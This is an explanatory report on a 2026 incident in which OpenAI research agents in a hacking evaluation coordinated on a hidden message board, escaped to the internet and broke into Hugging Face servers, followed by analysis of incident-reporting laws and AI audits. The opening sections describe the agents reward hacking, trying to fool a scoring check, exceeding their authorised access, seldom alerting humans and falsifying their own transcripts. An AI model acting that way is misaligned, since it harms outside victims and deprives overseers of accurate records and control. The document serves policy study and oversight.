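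On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents. Some agents that were stuck found they could leave messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software. Between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, trade ways to cheat and assign one another jobs. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

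Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because ExploitGym's published paper had led them to expect that the scoring program would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but much of what the agents did next, including the attack, was an attempt to fool one.

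The agents searched for clues about the scoring, and some looked for them on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon another agent ran commands there. About 700 agents joined in. OpenAI later found that they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped suddenly at about 01:30 on 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

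These models write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators could read what each agent had considered. Many agents noted that Hugging Face lay outside their task, but few held back. One called the attack malicious and did not take part. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records for agents that had thought of alerting a human. They found between three and six, none of which did so.

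Accounts of the agents' motive differ. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had wanted test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly after information about the scoring. In August, OpenAI still described the search for solutions as a main cause, but acknowledged that many agents had had the correct flag for days. The outside researchers' explanation fits that fact better, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. If their explanation is right, hiding the answers more carefully would probably not have prevented the attack.

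### The warnings inside OpenAI

The agents had escaped their controls before the July attack. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on the same internal service, asking others for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and that day they used leaked credentials to create storage on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack. Its staff noticed some of the earlier activity as it happened.

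| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
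| 5 July | Signs, after an outage, that agents had taken administrator control of the service | Took the service offline, replaced it, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the service's credentials | Began stopping the ExploitGym tests |

OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about, then restarted the same kind of test with the same research model. The agents found another way out and were back on the internet within minutes of midnight on 8 July.

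Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI's report as an admission that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The most serious warning was the alert of 27 June. Responders saw the agents' message board two weeks before the attack, understood which test had caused it, and let the test continue. The Pirbright institute at least told its regulator about the valve failures of 2006, but the warnings at OpenAI stayed inside the company and apparently did not reach everyone there who needed them.

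### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, three days after shutting the agents out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the attacker had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with its public models and had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face could not tell from the more than 17,000 events in its logs which model was responsible.

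Its staff first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so the staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's internal service in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its part in the breach the next day.

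The announcement left out a great deal. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident the day before. OpenAI added some facts on 28 July, including that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. It published its full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after it first acknowledged its part in the breach. Wijk and colleagues published their own report the same day.

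### OpenAI's explanation and its changes

OpenAI blames four tendencies in its models. The agents sought credit for tasks in ways that nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. They kept going when a task looked impossible, found unauthorised ways to communicate, and adopted goals from one another. A training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. OpenAI thinks the secret communication grew out of other training that taught agents to work together.

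OpenAI also argues that its products are much safer than the models in the test. After the incident, it measured how often a model attacked the surrounding systems during ExploitGym and found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than 100-fold. That should reassure customers, but the agents escaped from a research environment where those controls were off. Any developer that wants to measure a model's full hacking ability will have a similar reason to turn such controls off.

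OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July and locked the model away. It has restricted internet access across its research systems and put stronger barriers around risky tests. It is also extending automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. A new procedure will settle who has the authority to order a pause.

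The pausing rule addresses the failure of 27 June most directly, because it would require staff to have a reason to continue the test rather than a reason to stop it. Better detection alone would have achieved less, because the June alert had worked.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate after studying the incident in detail, so the estimate is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of failure. OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board have reviewed the changes. Both bodies belong to OpenAI, which can relax the new rules whenever it chooses.

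### What the outside investigators could see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and worked in its offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them but let them use its models for free, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

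OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and, by the end, about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They also questioned nine of OpenAI's researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They therefore lacked even black-box access to that model and had only a form of what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. They could read what its agents had done in July but could not test what the model would do in other circumstances.

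The evidence improved between visits. The investigators first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They could trace three of 15 messages about the attack. They told OpenAI that most of the activity seemed to be missing, and OpenAI then supplied every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the board. With the larger set, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them.

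The investigators discovered only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They estimate that more than 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. Their report would have missed this if the investigation had ended after the two days first planned.

Many transcripts ran to millions of words or parts of words, far more than three people could read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis and checked what they could by hand. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught the model making mistakes and describing deceptive conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board's records, but could not rule that out. Agents had gained administrator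 access by 19 July, before OpenAI copied the records on 20 July.

### What they agreed not to examine

The agreement set seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, the instructions they received, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, and how the agents worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had extended, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

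OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. They exclude late May, when its staff first noticed the message board, and the days up to 19 July, when agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July fall within the dates, but the agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI responded well to them. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the tests continued. The security firm CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had hired the firm to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

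Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, criticised these limits in September, and its account is mostly accurate. The dates cover 18 days, as it reported, and OpenAI has acknowledged irregular activity from May. The evidence does not establish its claim that the investigators excluded the safeguards "at OpenAI's behest", because Wijk and colleagues write that they agreed to the exclusions but do not state who proposed them. Mission Local also described the attack as essentially an attempt to steal the test answers, which is the motive the investigators thought less important.

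OpenAI could also remove anything from the published report that was not already public, except the general terms of the agreement. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether they thought anything important was missing. They state that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but a company that removed something embarrassing would at least risk a public complaint.

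Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they worried a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, METR had no fee to lose, but it will need a company's permission to investigate the next incident.

METR and Redwood had neither the NTSB's subpoena power nor its freedom to write the final analysis without the company. But they worked quickly, publishing four weeks after the agreement. METR had called for investigations that also cover the causes in training and the likely effect of a company's remedies. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The resulting report describes in detail what the agents did but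 hardly examines how OpenAI behaved.

### Other cases, and how long they stayed private

Other unauthorised intrusions by AI agents became public in the following weeks. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Mission Local reports that Meta's systems also gained access to an outside organisation's systems. It cites a September Reuters report that linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May.

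The table measures each delay from the start of the event.

| Case | When it happened | When it became public | Who disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access inside OpenAI | From 12 May | August | OpenAI | About 3 months |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | 5 days |
| OpenAI's part in that breach | 11–13 July | 21 July | OpenAI | 10 days |
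| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months |
| German website | May | September | Reuters | More than 3 months |

The quickest disclosure came from a victim, Hugging Face, which had customers to warn and no reason to protect the attacker. When no victim had already gone public, developers took months to disclose. They may not have known for part of that time what their agents had done, so a long delay does not prove concealment. But OpenAI's staff had noticed the message board by late May, so ignorance cannot explain all of the delay in that case. The table includes only cases that somebody disclosed, and there may be others.

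An early warning would have helped other companies. Wijk and colleagues note that other developers' agents have also set up improvised message boards. Like United before the TWA crash in 1974, OpenAI did not warn its competitors. It had no obligation to, and its own leaders had not yet understood what the agents were doing.

### The public inquiries

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew who was behind it. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

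On 10 August, a California legislative committee held a hearing at which a state official testified that the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for important records but had obtained little, Mission Local reported in September. Individual members can only request records, but a congressional committee can issue a subpoena. Bonta can also issue subpoenas to demand documents and question witnesses before he decides whether to sue.

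Bonta could therefore pursue the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate. He could ask what the team that saw the message board in May told its managers, and who decided on 27 June to continue the test. He could also ask for older evidence. OpenAI rebuilt the internal service in July without the earlier messages, and the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. But OpenAI reports that it preserved the old service's storage, so the messages from May and June may still exist.

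Any public body would have trouble reading such evidence. The outside investigators needed a vast amount of computing for 18 days and relied on OpenAI's own model. A state investigator who did the same would be using the company's product to help judge the company. The alternatives are to pay for a competitor's model, whose filters may block the material as they did for Hugging Face, or to run an open model on government computers.

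## Laws that require AI incidents to be reported

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California already had a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from the governor's emergency office told legislators that the breach did not meet the law's threshold. New York and Illinois have copied California's definition almost word for word, so the same gap will exist there once their laws take effect in 2027. European Union rules cover more kinds of harm, and OpenAI notified authorities there.

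### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Mission Local reports that it would have required frontier developers to determine whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut a model down. Eight members of Congress from California told Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and he vetoed the bill that September.

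Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, put those recommendations into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI* (2025) notes.

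Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill's text gives him some support. It would have required developers to report an incident within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model had acted without a user's request. A developer could have disputed whether the breach increased that risk, but could not have declined to report it just because nobody was hurt.

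### Who must report, and to whom

The three state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents. A "large" frontier developer, one whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, has further duties, such as publishing a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A code of practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

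The state columns in the table follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
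| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised totals each year from 2027 | Anonymised totals each year from 2028 | Anonymised totals each year from 2029 | No duty to publish incident reports |
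| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Illinois adopted its law on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. Its requirements for safety frameworks and outside audits begin a year later.

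California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states these penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller developers must report incidents but face no fine under these laws for failing to. California's maximum is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company it can apply to. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Act delayed that power until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the breach.

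### The breach under the state definition

A critical safety incident is any one of four events, which the three states define in the same words. Jonathan Snow, the emergency office official who testified, gave only an overall conclusion, so the results for each clause in this table are an unofficial reading of the statute.

| Clause | What happened in July | Unofficial reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, results in death or bodily injury | Agents downloaded private code, and nobody was hurt | Not met |
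| Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Agents carried out a cyberattack on their own, with no reported deaths or damage near $1 billion | Not met |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, and nobody was hurt | Not met |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents used a hidden message board, and some falsified records of their own actions | Arguable |

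The second clause depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which covers a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did the second and third. But the risk must also be of a single incident that helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An autonomous attack that cost its victim $900 million and injured nobody would not qualify.

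Only the fourth clause can apply before anyone is harmed. The agents' secret messages and their attempts to fool the scoring check may amount to the deception it covers. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests probably does not apply. Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but only this clause has that limit, and it excludes only tests designed to provoke the deception.

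OpenAI could reply that the agents aimed to deceive a scoring program rather than the company's safety monitoring, and that the falsified entries were small experiments. It could also deny that any of this "materially" increased the risk of a catastrophe. The law gives no method for measuring such an increase, so a court could decide either way.

The hearing did not settle the point. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, listed the thresholds as computing power, money, 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. Neither she nor Snow mentioned deception. OpenAI's witness said that the company could not yet legally classify the incident. Snow also spoke 16 days before the public learned, from reports by OpenAI and the outside investigators, that agents had falsified records. His office still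 defended its position in September.

The whole definition applies only to frontier models, and OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train the research model that most of the agents ran on. Bauer-Kahan said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If she meant the threshold for computing power, outside analysts disagreed at the time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported their estimate that a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, already exceeded it.

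The attorney general may be able to use SB 53 against OpenAI even if the breach was not reportable. The law requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, which must describe how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the test continue broke a commitment in its framework, the company could owe a penalty.

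### The breach under EU rules

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. It must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

On an unofficial reading, the breach clearly fits neither of the first two. A violation of data-protection rules might satisfy the third, but Hugging Face did not report that the intruder had exposed people's private data. The fourth depends on whether running commands on Hugging Face's servers and copying private code count as serious harm to property.

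The code of practice fits this incident more closely, because its timetable has a separate entry for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The developer has five days to report after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. However, the Act regulates models placed on the EU market, and most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale.

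OpenAI notified EU authorities about the incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara that the research organisation GovAI published in September 2026. A developer may notify a regulator as a precaution, so this does not show that OpenAI thought it had to. GovAI also points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation after a report or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

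### Confidential reports and public totals

California's form for reporting AI incidents must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law does not require the developer to give a cause or explain how it will prevent a repeat, although the incident form that NIH drafted for laboratories has boxes for both. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

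The emergency office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. Members of the public can report incidents through the state's portal, so Hugging Face could have done so itself.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) exempts these reports from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The emergency office and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That list does not include other AI developers, the companies most likely to have the same fault in their own systems.

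The public will see only the annual report, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents that the office has reviewed. The federal totals for laboratory accidents are also anonymised and aggregated, but they cover hundreds of organisations and include accidents that hurt nobody. Only a few companies train frontier models, so the Californian total may be zero, or small enough for readers to guess which company it refers to. The total will also leave out the Hugging Face breach if the office counts only events that meet its interpretation of the statutory definition. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the portal had received any reports, Snow said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents but gave no number.

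Large developers must also send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. An earlier draft would have required developers to publish this information. According to CalMatters, Wiener told a legislative hearing that the revised bill made the reports confidential because the models were not yet public.

These summaries may be more useful to the state than the incident reports, because they are due every three months whether or not anything has gone wrong. They could warn officials about a model the company has not released. But the developer writes them, and in California it can propose a different, reasonable schedule. New York's law requires the state office to agree to any change. None of the three laws defines "internal use", so a developer might argue that a safety test like ExploitGym is not internal use.

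The main criticism of SB 53 is that officials have no systematic way to check what companies tell them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Snow acknowledged that the state had learned of the summer 2026 incidents from companies' voluntary public statements, which supports that argument.

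### Whistleblowers as a second source

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish or silence a "covered employee" who discloses certain dangers. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or even the emergency office that receives the company's own reports.

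The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

Suppose that on 27 June an engineer at OpenAI had thought it reckless to let the test continue. If her job was to keep the network running, SB 53's whistleblower protections might not have covered her. If they did, she would still have needed reason to believe that the agents could cause a catastrophe or that her managers were breaking the company's published framework. Believing that the agents might hack another company would not have been enough by itself. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, protects other employees who report violations, but a near miss may not be a violation.

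An employee who sues her company for retaliation has to show only that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in its decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her even without the disclosure. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the disclosures every quarter, except any that accuse them. At OpenAI, such a channel might have brought the early warnings to senior leaders, but only if someone had thought the matter serious enough to report. Even then, the quarterly report could have arrived after the attack.

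The whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident. It covers models below the computing threshold and includes the theft of model weights that causes property damage without injury. The definition only determines which employees are covered and does not add to the dangers they may report.

New York left whistleblower protections out of its final AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but Illinois included them in its own, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

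### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations for American states and the EU. The table sets each beside the relevant facts of the Hugging Face breach.

| Recommendation | Relevance to the breach |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Staff had seen the message board before the attack, and no outsider heard about it |
| Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use | The agents were taking an internal test |
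| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's consent and agreed not to assess its safeguards |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its source | Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | OpenAI rebuilt the service that held the message board without its earlier messages |
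| Pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports | An early report could have become evidence against OpenAI |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI can relax its new rules whenever it chooses |

Requiring companies to report near misses would make the most difference. OpenAI's responders traced the message board to ExploitGym on 27 June. If OpenAI had been required to report this within 72 hours, the state would have known by 30 June, 11 days before the attack. Under California's present limit of 15 days, the report would not have been due until 12 July, after agents had run commands on Hugging Face's servers. A wider definition of a reportable incident would therefore have needed a shorter deadline to give any warning. Officials would also have needed the expertise to see that the message board was dangerous, which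 OpenAI's own staff did not fully grasp.

The state laws already meet part of the second recommendation, because their definitions are not limited to models on sale. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but on 22 August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen the law's cybersecurity rules (Goryachev 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). Monitoring by developers would help them discover incidents, but the state would still not learn of those incidents unless the legislature also changed the definition of what developers must report.

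SB 53 requires developers to preserve very little data. A developer that redacts a safety document before publishing it must keep the full version for five years. The law has no similar rule for logs, transcripts or messages between agents, although investigators of the July breach depended on these records. Keeping everything would be expensive, so a practical rule might require developers to keep all logs for a short period, and for longer once staff suspect an incident.

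Safe harbours are harder to design. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argued that protection from liability could overcome developers' reluctance to disclose. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but an injured person's lawyer could still obtain the company's own copy through a court. Pilots who report to NASA avoid a penalty for an inadvertent mistake but get no immunity for accidents, and AI rules could draw a similar line. A developer that promptly reported the message board might escape a fine for the lapse that allowed it. If the same agents later broke into another company, the victim should still be able to sue and to use the underlying logs.

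### Objections to wider reporting

California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable for crimes unrelated to the company's models, such as when a criminal tricks an employee into revealing a password and steals the payroll, and GovAI does not propose to cover them. A legislature could require a report whenever a developer's own model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, whatever the damage. That rule would have covered the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta without extending to payroll theft of this kind.

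Another objection is that wider rules would create too much paperwork for companies and officials. Computer systems produce so many alarms that a duty to report every suspicious event would be useless. At the August hearing, a witness from the security company Palo Alto Networks said its operations centre handles about 90 billion events a day and narrows them down to a few cases that need a person's attention.

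Anthropic's experience suggests that a well-chosen definition of a reportable incident would produce few reports. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, or one per 47,000 records. Most of the work was probably in the search, which a careful developer would want to do anyway. The count would be higher if the law also covered failed attempts, and much higher if it covered every time a model misled its developer. The burden would be greatest for smaller companies, although the present laws exempt any developer below the computing threshold.

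SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold but does not require it. Anthropic's witness said that one of the models in the company's incidents was not a frontier model, and suggested that legislators reconsider the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them.

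Others object to any state regulation of AI. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he had no regrets, because the federal government should regulate AI. Under a single national rule, developers would not have to meet several deadlines and fill in several forms for one incident, and an AI agent that attacks a company in another state or country concerns more than California. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

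Each of the state laws lets officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then comply by following it. OpenAI (2025) had asked California to also accept a developer's signature on the EU code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency, as compliance with state rules. SB 53 does not recognise the EU code for this purpose, and a private agreement with an agency does not obviously qualify as a law, regulation or guidance document.

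Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 provides that it would yield if Congress did. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026. That November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report advising California on how to implement SB 53, described federal policy as unsettled. It also said California still needed to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

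If federal reporting rules are adopted, some states will be better informed than others. New York requires a developer that follows a designated federal standard to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to the federal government. California has no such requirement, so its officials could again have to learn of an incident at a California company from the company's public statement or from the federal government.

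## Audits of frontier AI developers

A state official who receives an incident report from an AI developer has little to go on beyond the developer's own account. An outside audit could check that account and find weaknesses before they cause an incident. But at the end of 2025, most outside assessors had no more access to AI models than ordinary customers did, according to Brundage and colleagues. The few with better access worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence what these assessors tested and published. Most assessments measured what models could do and covered little of how companies managed risk.

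Anthropic and OpenAI have since let a few outsiders see much more, on terms that each company negotiated for itself.

### What an audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine four kinds of risk: misuse of AI systems, unintended behavior by those systems, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harm to users from their relationship with an AI, such as emotional dependence. California's and New York's laws leave out the last. For each risk, auditors would judge a company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

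The auditor would judge the whole company, because she can be right about the one model she examined and still mislead everyone about the danger. The paper describes four ways this can happen:

- The company has many models, and the auditor sees the best-behaved one. Internal versions may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions.
- The company changes the system after the audit, perhaps by giving the model a new tool or loosening a filter.
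- Safe parts make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm inside software that chains many steps together.
- The company guards its public product well but its model weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards.

The Hugging Face breach is an example of the first problem. An auditor who examined only ChatGPT in June 2026 could truthfully have reported strong controls and missed the research model behind most of the attack.

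Auditors would also look at computing hardware and governance. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so records of computing use can reveal a project the company did not mention. For governance, auditors would look at who makes decisions, how staff escalate problems and whether managers tolerate cutting corners.

Several employees of groups that already assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, helped write the paper. Their experience is relevant, but their employers would gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

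### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide their scale of confidence into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, some internal documents, key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
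| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs and computing records, past incidents, decision records, staff across the company | $1 million or more | Faults outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models, any system or decision, all relevant staff, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, compromised hardware |
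| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, tests of the chips, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, and they suggest the United States and China might one day need it to check an agreement on AI safety.

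The cost estimates are rough, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the biggest companies. Even the smallest developer that counts as "large" under the state laws would spend less than 0.2% of its annual revenue on a $1 million audit.

An audit's AAL describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor. Customers could easily assume that a company with an AAL-3 audit must be safer than a rival with an AAL-1 audit. Financial auditors have had a similar problem for decades, because much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise less than that.

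### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims, "Our monitoring covers every AI agent we run inside the company, and staff review every serious alert." The figures below are invented.

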